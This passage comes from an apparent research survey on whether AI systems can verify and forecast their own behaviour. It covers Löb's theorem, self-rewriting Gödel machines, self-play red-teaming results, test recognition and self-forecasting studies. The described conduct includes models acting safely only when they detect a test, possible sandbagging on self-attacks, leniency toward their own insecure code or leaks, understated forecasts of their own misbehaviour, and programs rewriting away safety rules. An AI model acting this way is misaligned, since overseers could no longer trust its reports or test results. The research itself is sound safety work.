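Weaver's own solution keeps Löb's theorem and adds a second notion, assertibility, alongside provability. A sentence is *assertible* if there is a perfect rational justification for it. The rules allow inferring "A is assertible" from A, but they don't include the general principle that whatever is assertible is true. The logic is also intuitionistic, so it doesn't assume "X or not X" when X is about assertibility.

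These restrictions prevent the usual paradoxes. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L is true, then L is assertible by the first rule, which contradicts L. So L is false. If we also assumed that whatever is assertible is true, it would follow that L isn't assertible. But that is what L states, so L would be true as well as false. Without that assumption, the argument doesn't reach a contradiction.

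A system with this notion can prove that all of its own theorems are assertible, and that its own consistency is assertible. Weaver also proves that if the underlying axioms are sound, the system never proves a false sentence of arithmetic or proves that one is assertible. M's owner could therefore let M act on whatever it proves to be assertible, and M could then use its assistant's results without checking them. The owner has to assume from outside the system that the axioms are sound, but this seems reasonable because anyone who lets M act on proofs already assumes it.

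Ahrenbach instead changes the logic of knowledge and belief. Standard logics of knowledge contain the axiom "if the agent knows P, then P is true", and the agent knows this axiom. If the logic also meets the conditions for Löb's theorem, the agent knows every P, including 0 = 1. The usual logic of belief leads to a similar contradiction if it assumes that the agent's beliefs are consistent. One could object that these logics normally contain no sentences like L. Ahrenbach answers that common knowledge ("everybody knows this sentence") already refers to itself, but this answer is weak because logicians have added common knowledge to the standard logics and proved that the resulting logics are consistent.

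Ahrenbach blocks Löb's theorem by dropping the rule that an agent who believes something also believes that it believes it. The replacement is a milder rule that an agent believes P only if it considers it possible that it knows P. Losing the original rule is awkward for self-forecasting, because M might believe that a file is safe to delete without believing that it believes this.

It also isn't enough for knowledge, as an argument Richard Montague published in 1963 shows. Let Q be the sentence "the agent doesn't know Q". If the agent knew Q, then Q would be true, and the agent wouldn't know it. So the agent doesn't know Q. That is what Q states, so we have proved Q, and an agent that knows every theorem of its logic must know Q, which is a contradiction. The argument assumes only that whatever the agent knows is true and that the agent knows every theorem. Ahrenbach's logics keep both assumptions,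 and the argument doesn't use the rule that Ahrenbach removes. These logics avoid Löb's theorem, but their account of knowledge is still contradictory if they admit a sentence like Q. This argument doesn't apply to belief, because beliefs may be false.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it proves that rewriting now has a higher expected utility than continuing to search for something better. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal because the comparison covers every alternative the search could still find.

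Zhang and colleagues derive a similar machine from Kleene's recursion theorem. They extend their self-simulating program to also score the simulation's result and output a modified version of its own code, which then does the same. If the scoring step is a proof checker and the modifying step is a search for proofs, the two designs make exactly the same sequence of rewrites, so Schmidhuber's guarantee applies to both.

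A Gödel machine's guarantee requires true axioms, including those that describe its hardware and surroundings. Zhang and colleagues argue that consistency is enough, so that a rewrite must be better if consistent axioms prove it is. But consistent axioms can be false. For example, Gödel's second theorem implies that if the axioms of arithmetic are consistent, adding the false axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent" does not cause a contradiction.

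Zhang and colleagues also prove that no program can decide, for every possible successor, whether it is an improvement. They apply Rice's theorem to the property of performing above some threshold. Particular rewrites may still be easy to prove useful, such as replacing a slow sorting routine with a faster one that gives the same results. The Gödel machine makes only the rewrites it can prove useful, while current self-improving systems test their changes on benchmarks.

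A further result is that no safety rule inside such a program's own code is permanently protected, because some series of rewrites removes it. If the scoring step penalizes such rewrites, another rewrite can remove the scoring step. Zhang and colleagues conclude that only a barrier outside the program, which the program cannot alter, can protect a rule unconditionally. The proof shows that these rewrites are possible for a program whose scoring step accepts every rewrite, but not that a program with a stricter scoring step would ever make them.

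### Proofs up to a given length

The consistency statement in Gödel's second theorem covers proofs of every length. Let Con(n) be the sentence "no proof in S of at most n symbols leads to a contradiction". If S is consistent, it can prove Con(n) for any particular n by checking every string of at most n symbols, but the length of this proof grows exponentially with n. With 50 different symbols, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of 1,000 symbols.

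Pavel Pudlák found much shorter proofs in the 1980s. For a large class of natural theories, the length of the shortest proof of Con(n) in the theory itself is at most polynomial in n (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017, *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*). If the polynomial were n², a million symbols would be enough for n = 1,000. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because S proves Con(1,000), Con(1,001) and so on one at a time but can't prove the single statement that Con(n) holds for every n.

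S seems to lack such short proofs for statements about much stronger theories. Let S⁺ be S plus the axiom that S is consistent. Pudlák conjectures that S has no proofs of polynomial length for the corresponding statements about S⁺. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) extends the conjecture to every theory that proves S consistent. Nobody has proved either version.

The proofs can't reassure someone who doubts S. If S contained a short contradiction, it would still prove Con(n), because an inconsistent system proves every statement. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes a skeptic called Ulphia who accepts only some weaker theory. If a related conjecture is true, any proof we can show her in that theory rules out only contradictions much shorter than the proof, so she might reasonably keep looking for a longer contradiction.

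Length limits can let M, which already relies on S, avoid the Löbian obstacle. Suppose M′ also reasons in S, but acts only on proofs of at most n symbols, and a timer stops each of its commands after a fixed number of steps. If M′ proved that a command leaves the log intact, but the command then deleted it, the record of the run would give a proof of the opposite, at most k symbols long for some k. The two proofs would combine into a contradiction of roughly n + k symbols. M can rule this out by proving Con for a slightly larger number, so it can trust M′ without weakening the axioms.

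The length limit may shrink instead. If proving Con(n) takes n² symbols, a system limited to proofs of 10¹² symbols can approve a successor limited to about a million, which can approve one limited to about a thousand. The guarantee doesn't cover commands without a timer or goals without a deadline. It also depends on S describing the server correctly. If an axiom gives the wrong location for the log, M′ can prove from consistent axioms that deleting the real log is harmless.

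### Systems that don't act on proofs

An ordinary language model doesn't prove anything before it issues a command, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent M from predicting, confidently and correctly, that its next version will leave the log alone. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. A logical inductor, for example, can approximately trust its later beliefs.

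Removing the obstacle doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to trust itself. Demski and colleagues sketch proofs that certain expected-utility maximizers never strictly prefer to modify themselves. The proofs assume that the agent's results depend only on what it does, not on how it is built, and that its separate choices don't work against each other. Suppose an agent has to press a button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too, and it would have done better to modify itself beforehand. The second assumption excludes such cases. Demski and colleagues concede that the agent then trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good.

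The five-and-ten problem can also arise without proofs, as it did for the agent that never opened a backup tool because it wrongly expected to misuse it. Demski and Garrabrant argue that nobody can yet write down, in general, what a reasoner should expect from an act it knows it won't perform. They don't expect intelligent machines to struggle with choosing ten dollars over five, any more than people do.

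Löb's theorem can still affect a language model if its developers require a proof checker to approve what it does. Suppose M writes the code for M′, and the software installs M′ only if there is a formal proof that M′ is safe. If M′ will act on whatever the same checker accepts, the proof has to show that the checker's axioms are reliable. Those axioms can't prove their own reliability, whether a person or a language model writes the proof. The company can avoid the problem by keeping an outer layer that no version of M can alter and that blocks every command affecting the log. A proof that this layer works doesn't have to mention anything that M′ might prove.

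## Can a system find its own failures?

One recorded run is enough to prove that M can delete the log. If an engineer records the input, the seed and the deletion, anybody with a copy of M can repeat the run and confirm the failure. Proving that M will never delete the log may be impossible in practice. A thousand runs without a deletion don't rule out a deletion with a different input or seed.

### Finding and certifying

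The question "Is there an input on which M deletes the log?" is therefore semi-decidable, even if M's inputs can have any length and its runs have no time limit. A searcher can't simply finish one input before starting the next, because the first run might never end. It can instead run the first input for one step, then the first two inputs for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on. Every input eventually gets as many steps as it needs, so the search will reach a deletion if there is one. If there is none, the search goes on forever. (With a maximum prompt length and a timer it would end, but only after more runs than anyone could carry out.)

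If M samples its output, a searcher can also confirm in finite time that some input leads to a deletion with a probability above one in a thousand. The searcher adds up the probabilities of that input's outputs that cause a deletion until the total passes the threshold.

The diagonal argument limits such searches. Suppose R is a red-teaming program that always finishes. It reads a program's text and outputs either an input on which that program supposedly deletes the log or the words "none found". Let C be a program that ignores its input, runs R on C's own text, deletes the log if R outputs "none found", and otherwise stops. If R outputs "none found", C deletes the log on every input, and R has missed every failure. If R outputs an input, C keeps the log on that input, and R has raised a false alarm.

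However, C's failure is easy to find, because anyone who runs C on any input will see the log disappear. R misses it only because C runs R first, so R runs out of time before it can run C to the end. A red-teamer with a little more time would find the failure on the first try, and so would the endless search, which never outputs "none found". The diagonal argument shows only that no search can always finish and be right about every program, not that any particular failure is impossible to find.

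M's failures are hard to find for more ordinary reasons. A rare failure can be computationally infeasible to find, even with full access to the model's weights. The searcher also has to recognize a failure. This is easy when a file disappears and much harder when an answer is subtly misleading, so developers often use another language model as the judge. If the judge can't recognize a certain kind of failure, trying more inputs won't help the searcher find it.

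### One model as attacker and defender

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* describes Self-RedTeam, a method that trains one model as both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, the defender answers it, and a separate classifier judges the answer. The attacker wins if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request. Without the second condition, the defender could win by refusing everything. In each role, the model reasons privately before writing the text that the other role receives.

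The method comes with a theorem about an idealized version of this game. The defender's reward is −1 for an unsafe response and between 0 and 1 for a safe one, and the attacker tries to make that reward as low as possible. At a Nash equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every prompt. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the defender responds unsafely to some prompt x.
2. The attacker could then send x every time and hold the defender's reward at −1. At equilibrium the attacker does at least this well, so the defender's expected reward is −1.
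3. The defender could instead refuse every prompt, which is safe and earns at least 0.
4. The defender would gain by switching, so this wasn't an equilibrium.

"Safe" means safe according to the classifier. The guarantee also requires that the attacker be free to send any prompt. If the training rules forbid some attackers, it covers only the rest. The proof also assumes the defender always gives the same response to a given prompt. If the defender samples its responses, the same reasoning shows only that its *expected* reward on each prompt is at least 0. A defender could meet that standard while answering some prompt excellently 60% of the time and unsafely 40% of the time.

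A larger gap, which the paper acknowledges, is that the theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't show that training reaches one. The developers couldn't easily check whether it had, because a single bad prompt means that the model is not at equilibrium. Confirming the equilibrium is therefore at least as hard as confirming that there are no bad prompts.

The researchers trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On one benchmark of disguised harmful requests, the largest model's rate of harmful responses fell from 74% to 37%. Training only the defender, against a fixed collection of attacks, reduced the rate to about 50%. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters improved more, from 68% to 21%, but became somewhat worse at following ordinary instructions.

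During training, the defender came to resist its own attacker almost every time. Outside attackers succeeded much more often. X-Teaming, which uses other models to plan attacks over several turns of conversation, still succeeded against the three trained Qwen models in 62% to 80% of cases, compared with 76% to 88% before training. A model's failure to find attacks that work on itself can therefore reflect the attacker's limits as much as the defender's strength.

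The researchers also trained an attacker against a defender that never changed. The attacker ended up using a single tactic in 86% of its attacks, whereas no tactic made up more than 30% when both roles kept learning. We would expect this, since an attack that works keeps earning the reward until the defender learns to resist it.

### Many defenders

OpenAI's GPT-Red comes close to attacking itself, because Wallace and colleagues started it from the weights of GPT-5.5 and included GPT-5.5 among the models it attacked. In each round, the training software chooses a task, a defender, a goal and a place where the attacker may insert text. GPT-Red tests draft attacks on the defender, then submits a final one. It earns a reward if the final attack works and stays within the rules, while the defender earns one for resisting and finishing its original task. OpenAI used about as much computing power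 for this training as for the reinforcement learning of one of its recent production models.

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, even though the defender was learning too. The attacker is rewarded for success but not for variety, so once it has one reliable method, it gains little by looking for another. Adding defenders that were robust to different kinds of attack changed this, because no single method worked on all of them and the attacker had to look for each one's weakness. When an attacker was trained against nine frozen models, attacks that succeeded on one did not always work on the other eight.

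GPT-Red found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, and in one set of scenarios it succeeded more often than human red-teamers. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of one particularly difficult class of attacks, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1. In an exercise modeled on a public red-teaming competition, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 in fewer than 4% of attempts.

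That last figure may overstate GPT-5.6's robustness, because the model had trained on attacks from the same attacker. It also resisted every attack that people had written for the competition, which is better evidence of general robustness. But those people wrote their attacks before GPT-5.6 existed and couldn't adapt them to it. On several sets of attacks and tasks that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between half and 89% of the attacks. Wallace and colleagues add that humans may find whole classes of attack that GPT-Red misses, and that GPT-Red has trained less on images and long conversations.

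### Asking a model for its own weak inputs

A more direct approach is to ask M for an input on which it would break a given rule. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose training models to do this. The model reads a rule, names an input, and then responds to that input. The score is 0 if the response breaks the rule and −1 if it doesn't. Developers can collect the inputs that cause violations and train the model to follow the rule on them.

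An answer of this kind is both an attack and a self-forecast, because in naming x the model predicts that it will break the rule on x. If the model is deterministic, one run is enough to test that prediction. The task is therefore a good way to study failure-finding and self-prediction together, although a model could be good at naming a few weak inputs and still forecast poorly on ordinary ones.

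The model uses the same weights to name an input and to respond to it, so training can raise the score by making the model easier to break. Pres and colleagues warn that consistency scores can have degenerate solutions, and suggest combining them with ordinary training for helpfulness. Another remedy would be to run the named inputs on a frozen copy of the model, which training can't weaken. Self-RedTeam avoids the problem by rewarding the defender for resisting.

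### Does it help to be the target?

M might have an advantage in attacking itself because it shares its target's habits. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) splits the attacker's work into two jobs to see where such an advantage might lie. After a failed attack, a critic explains why it failed, and a proposer writes the next attempt. Either job can go to the session that just resisted the attack or to a separate session. All sessions in a comparison used the same underlying model, and software checked whether each attack achieved its goal in a simulated workplace.

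The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. In a direct attack, the harmful instruction comes from the user, and in an indirect attack, it is in something the agent reads.

| Critic | Proposer | Direct | Indirect | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate session | Separate session | 73.1% | 49.4% | 57.3% |
| Target session | Separate session | 76.0% | 56.8% | 63.2% |
| Target session | Target session | 53.7% | 42.8% | 46.2% |

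The target session was the better critic, apparently because it still had its instructions, observations and reasoning. Without the reasoning, later attacks succeeded 6 to 17 percentage points less often. But since both critics had the same weights, the experiment doesn't show that a model has special insight into its own habits. A different model with the same record of the session might do equally well.

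The target session was a poor proposer, partly because it often refused. Refusals rose from 13.9% of tasks to 47.8% when the target had to write the next attack on itself. In one setup with GPT-5.1, however, the target refused only 3.6% of the time and its attacks still got much worse. Kang and colleagues call this consistent with sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance, but don't claim to have shown a motive. If M searches for its own failures and reports none, it may have few failures, it may search badly, or it may have held back.

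### Leniency toward one's own work

A model may explain a failure well in the session where it happened, but be bad at judging in that session whether it failed at all. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the safety or correctness of actions, either in the conversation where the model had just taken the action or in a fresh one. The models tended to rate the same action as safer and more correct when it appeared as their own earlier output.

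In a test on code, models rating solutions in a fresh conversation ranked a working one above a broken one about 99% of the time. When they rated their own code in the same response where they wrote it, this fell to 89%, mainly because they rated broken code higher. In another test, the models became five times more likely to approve insecure code that they had written after reading planted instructions. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when it had leaked them itself. Giving the models more room to reason didn't reliably help.

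Telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect. The bias appeared when the layout of the conversation implied that the model was the author, and it was strongest when the model really had produced the action. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's ratings rose by less than 0.2 points out of 10 when Anthropic labeled a transcript as Claude's work. Khullar and colleagues' results suggest that a test that relies on such labels could miss most of the bias.

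Starting a fresh conversation is an easy remedy, but it may not help much in every task. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude Opus 4.6 and had models review them. On a combined measure of errors found and false alarms avoided, fresh sessions of the same model scored 28.6% and reviews in the original conversation scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

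### Shared blind spots

Starting a new conversation removes the context but leaves the weights unchanged. If M fails to identify a certain file as a log, a second copy of M will probably fail too, but a different model might identify it correctly.

Song found that one review by the original model and one by a different company's model together caught 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by the original model caught 42.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from the difference between the models. A small, cheap outside reviewer was no better than the original model. The records of the same-model reviews also contain no raw model output, which weakens the evidence.

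Two other comparisons support the same conclusion. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), five models looked for 24 known flaws in a benchmark. The best model found 13, and all five together found 20. In *Gym-Anything* (2026), a self-audit and an audit by a different model both found the main fault in a set of software tasks, but the different model also found three problems that the self-audit missed, including a wrong file path. This is only one example, but a second reader often catches simple factual errors like that one.

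How much a second model helps depends on how often both make the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, considered two models that judge the same claims. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rates at which they accept false claims, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. Both accept a false claim at the rate

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

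Suppose each of two models accepts 10% of false claims. If their errors are independent, the correlation ρ between them is 0, and both models accept 1% of false claims. If the second model is an exact copy run at temperature 0 on the same input, ρ is 1 and both accept 10%, so the copy catches none of the first model's errors. Both accept 4.2% when ρ is 0.36, and 3.3% when ρ is 0.26.

Gorbett and colleagues measured those two values of ρ for pairs from the same family and pairs from different families, using one way of reading the models' internal states. The correlation was lower across families, but the rate of shared errors only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the internal states, the rate of shared errors was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). A second model is therefore much better than an exact copy, but its accuracy matters more than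 who made it. We also can't count on progress to make models' errors more independent, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

Some shared errors are detectable even when nobody knows the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately about pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, for example that one number is larger than another and that it is smaller. If two models both accept both statements, both must have made a mistake. At comparable rates of acceptance, up to 37% of the claims on which two models agreed were false, and contradictions alone established at least 11%. A contradiction proves an error, but this check can't certify that a model is right, because a model that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one is also consistent.

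### Systems that recognize a test

So far the target has behaved the same way whether or not anyone was testing it. Suppose instead that M keeps the log whenever its input looks like a test and deletes it otherwise. The engineer runs a thousand tests, sees no deletion, and wrongly forecasts that M will keep the log on the real server.

M now resembles a contrarian program, although it never sees the forecast. M only has to respond to signs of a test, because the behavior that leads the engineer to forecast "keeps" depends on conditions that will be absent later. M may have learned different habits for text that resembles an exam, which doesn't require a plan to deceive her.

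Unlike a contrarian, which defeats every definite forecast it reads, this M can't defeat a test whose input is exactly what it would receive in real use. It deletes the log on ordinary inputs, which a systematic search would include. Recognition of tests is a practical limit on testing, and how serious it is depends on how easily models can tell tests from real use.

AI models can distinguish tests from real use quite well. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) had 12 models judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the open-source models would rank the test as more test-like about 80% of the time. On some benchmarks, three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave an average probability above 83% that the transcript came from a test.

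A model's unprompted remarks are a poor guide to this ability. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked after a session whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But Opus 4.5 raised the possibility unprompted 11.0% of the time, compared with 2.3% for Opus 4.6. Counting only unprompted remarks would have suggested that the newer model was less aware of tests.

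Other counts of such remarks vary widely. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports them in roughly 9% of Claude Opus 4.7's transcripts from one alignment evaluation. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an extremely low rate but treats it as a lower bound, because models may be aware of a test without writing that they are. Researchers can also look for signs of suspicion in a model's internal activity. According to the summary *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic found such signs in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioral tests of Claude Mythos Preview.

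Recognizing a test matters only if it changes the model's behavior, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews several experiments that added or removed remarks about testing in a model's reasoning. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found little effect on the behavior of open-weight models. Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often, and Schoen and colleagues found that they reduced covert actions. In another experiment, models trained on documents about how evaluations work got better safety scores without ever mentioning a test. So a developer can't remove the problem by discarding the transcripts that mention a possible test.

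This uncertainty affects how much a good test result can show. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, found few cases of misbehavior in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra but more awareness of testing than before. According to the news outlet Transformer, Apollo concluded that the low rates "do not provide substantial evidence" about whether the model is aligned. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

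M's owner could make the test harder to recognize by recording real sessions and replaying them to a frozen copy. Until the copy acted differently from the recording, it would receive exactly what M received, so nothing in its input would reveal the test. After that, she would have to simulate the server's replies, and any mistake in the simulation could reveal the test. But if the copy tried to delete the log, that attempt would already be the failure she was looking for.

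## How well do current language models predict their own behavior?

The easiest way to find out what M would do with the log is to ask M. Since 2024, several groups have tested how accurate such answers are. Models can learn to predict small details of their next reply. They are much worse at predicting how often they will misbehave, and asking a model about AI systems in general usually gives as good a forecast as asking it about itself.

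### Scoring a self-forecast

Suppose M forecasts that it will delete the log in 5%, 10% and 20% of rollouts in three situations, and it actually does so in 10%, 20% and 40%. The correlation between forecasts and measured rates is 1, because the forecasts correctly reflect the relative risk of the three situations. But they are too low by about 12 percentage points on average. Researchers therefore report the average error as well as the correlation.

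The measured rates contain errors too. If M's true rate is 30% and an engineer runs 20 rollouts, her measurement will typically be off by about 10 percentage points, so even a perfect forecaster wouldn't reach a correlation of 1. Blandfort and Pawar estimate a perfect forecaster's score for each model and test, which they call the noise ceiling, and drop cases where it is below about 0.71.

A good score still doesn't show that M has any information specific to itself. If nearly all language models delete more logs when the disk is full, M could have learned this from text about AI systems, and it would then score well by describing a typical model. The self-specific signal is the part of M's accuracy beyond what a forecast about AI systems in general would achieve. Researchers isolate it by holding the information fixed and changing either the predictor or the system being predicted.

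### The dispute over privileged access

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behavior better than another model can. The researchers fine-tuned one model, meaning that they trained it further, to answer questions about how it would reply to hypothetical prompts, such as what the second character of its reply would be. They then trained a second model on the same record of the first model's behavior. In one comparison, the first model predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, and the second model predicted it correctly 31.8% of the time. The first model continued to predict itself accurately after the researchers deliberately changed its behavior. They concluded that it had privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer lacks. The method failed on longer outputs and on sycophancy.

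The advantage also depended on the fine-tuning. According to a comment on the post *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, GPT-3.5 without this training predicted its own behavior less accurately than Llama-70B predicted it.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raised a different objection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. A model resembles itself more than any other model, so if it answers every question about AI behavior from its own tendencies, its answers will fit similar models well and itself best, even without introspection. A fair test therefore has to compare the model with near-copies of itself.

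Song and colleagues tested 21 open models without fine-tuning them. They asked each model which of two sentences was better English, or which of two words better continued a text. They then compared its answers with the probabilities that it and other models gave to the same sentences or words. Some of the models differed from each other only in the random numbers that training started from. The more similar two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities, but a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than similarity alone would predict. The researchers acknowledge that larger or closed models might do better. Their result also doesn't refute a finding about models that had been trained to predict themselves.

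A second paper from the same group, *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025), counts a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything a third party could do with the same amount of computing or less. This standard makes sense for M's owner, who can always run a frozen copy of M. In the paper's experiment, four models wrote a sentence and then judged whether their own temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is, was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one. Their judgments were no more accurate than chance, or than those of other models that read the same sentences.

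Studies from 2026 still disagree. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models with 8 billion parameters to judge claims about their own behavior. Both improved substantially, but neither judged claims about itself better than the other model did after training on the same data. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had models explain their behavior and gave the explanations to separate predictor models. A model's own explanation helped the predictors more than one from an outside model, even a stronger one. Some of this advantage may come from reasoning text that the outside model never saw, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't write such text. The outside models came from different families, however, so this comparison doesn't answer the objection about similarity.

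### Nine evaluations and twelve models

Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates of behavior across situations. Their question is closer to what M's owner wants to know, such as whether an agent will delete a log, than a test of predicting the second character of a reply. They tested six small and mid-sized models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), running each frontier model with and without reasoning, for a total of twelve entries.

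Seven of the nine evaluations covered demographic bias, factual accuracy, sycophancy, reward hacking, misuse of tools under pressure, lying under pressure, and blackmail and similar acts by agents. The other two used a simulated airline, where a customer keeps demanding a change that company policy forbids. One measured how often the model made the change, and the other measured how often it transferred the customer to a human.

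For each situation, the researchers measured the model's rate and collected forecasts from several sources. The table gives average correlations with the measured rates.

| Source of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| The model about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| The model about itself, with its measured record in other situations | 0.19 |
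| Claude Sonnet 4 about the model, with the same record | 0.28 |
| The model about itself, with the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model about AI agents in general, with the exact test items | 0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, with the exact test items | 0.35 |
| The average measured behavior of the other models | 0.53 |

More information improved accuracy, but the word "you" made no detectable difference, since the gap between 0.24 and 0.28 could easily be chance. Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's answers with its own behavior and with other models' behavior. With the exact items, the correlations were 0.27 and 0.25, respectively.

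The last row isn't a fair rival in every respect, since somebody must first measure the other models on the same situations. It mainly shows how much of the behavior is common to all of them. If r is the correlation between a model's rates and the average of the others, and c is the noise ceiling, the share of reliable variation that could be specific to the model is

1 − (r/c)².

With r = 0.54 and c = 0.9, for example, the share is 64%. For factual accuracy, it was only about 4%, because the same subjects are hard for different models, so a model can't show much self-knowledge on that test even if it has it. For forbidden changes at the airline, the share was about 97%, so that test gave models much more room to show self-knowledge.

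On that airline test, self-forecasts with the test items scored 0.11, while forecasts about AI agents in general scored −0.09. Other models' answers about themselves scored 0.24, so the advantage of self-forecasts over general forecasts does not look like self-knowledge. All three figures are unreliable because each model had only seven situations in this test. The models also saw only the start of each conversation, so they may have failed to foresee what the customer would do.

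Blandfort and Pawar found that self-forecasts with the exact items still had a small correlation, 0.12, with the measured rates after they accounted for the average behavior of other models. That could reflect weak self-knowledge, or knowledge about AI systems that the behavior of these other models didn't reflect.

Frontier models didn't do detectably better than smaller models. On the four tests suitable for the comparison, their plain self-reports scored 0.02 higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so a small improvement is still possible. With the exact items, frontier models scored 0.36 and the smaller models 0.32, but the frontier models predicted the smaller models about as well as themselves. Some frontier models never misbehaved in a test, which left no differences between situations to predict. They may have been safe in those situations or may have recognized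 that they were being tested.

### The flattering bias

Asking a model about "you" instead of AI agents changes its forecasts but doesn't make them more accurate. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that had only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. With the exact items, the difference was 9 points. On factual accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves.

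Blandfort and Pawar read the answers that changed most. They found that a model tends to state a policy, such as "I would not", and forecast exactly 0% when asked what it would do. The same model estimates a frequency when asked about AI agents in general. On individual test items, models gave 0% for themselves and a higher figure for other agents in 27% of cases, and did the reverse in 3%.

A model might be able to predict its real rate but misreport it. Blandfort and Pawar tested this with a technique from surveys on embarrassing subjects. People report how many items on a list apply to them, but not which ones, and comparing the totals with and without the sensitive item shows how common the sensitive behavior is. The forecasts that models gave this way had a correlation of 0.00 with their behavior on four evaluations, so the added privacy did not uncover any accurate predictions that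 the models had withheld. But they caution that their methods can't completely separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

M's owner would therefore do better to ask M how often a capable AI agent would delete the log in this situation. The answer should be about as accurate as M's prediction of its own behavior and less flattering to M.

### Training a model on its own record

If a model can't predict how often it behaves a certain way, developers could measure the rate and teach it to the model. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four models and found a complication.

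Suppose M deletes the log in 30 of 100 rollouts, and its developers train it to forecast "30". Training adjusts the same weights that control what M does on the server, so afterward M might delete the log in only 12 of 100 rollouts. Its forecast of 30 would then match the old rollouts but not its current behavior. The developers could measure again and train M to forecast "12", but this might change its behavior again. They are finished only when a round of training leaves the behavior unchanged. Repeated retraining is used to find the same kind of fixed point in performative prediction. Here, though, the behavior changes because M's weights change, even if M never reads a forecast.

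In the experiment, models had to predict a kind of yes-bias in themselves, meaning how much more often a model endorses a behavior when endorsing it requires answering "yes" rather than "no". This bias differs a good deal between models, so predicting it requires knowledge of the particular model. In each training example, the model saw a few questions and had to predict how many of 100 similar ones it would answer with "yes". The correct answer was its own measured rate.

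All four models became better at predicting their own bias on new topics, but the bias itself shifted during training, by 0.27 in Llama-3.3-70B, 0.12 in Qwen2.5-72B, 0.05 in Gemma-4-31B and 0.04 in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For Llama, the correlation between the trained model's forecasts and its old behavior differed by 0.20 from the correlation with its new behavior. For Gemma, the difference was less than 0.01, so one round of training nearly reached a fixed point.

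The training also made some models behave more like other models. On the test of demographic bias, the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behavior rose by 0.22. But the correlation between Llama's behavior and the average behavior of other models, a forecast that uses no information from Llama, also rose, by 0.13. More than half of the apparent gain in self-knowledge therefore came from Llama becoming easier for anyone to predict.

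Blandfort and Pawar also repeated the kind of training that Binder and colleagues used, with 30,000 examples, but the models learned only a narrow skill. Llama's accuracy at predicting details of its next reply rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, while the correlation between its self-reported rates and its behavior rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Qwen3-30B showed the same pattern.

They suggest, but haven't tested, that when a model reads a prompt, its internal activity already contains information about the reply it is about to give, so training only has to connect a report to that information. A rate across hundreds of situations isn't present in the activity for one prompt, because it exists only as the result of running the model many times. If this is right, both groups could be correct, because they studied different abilities. M might be able to predict which command it will type next but not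 how often it deletes logs.

### More favorable evidence

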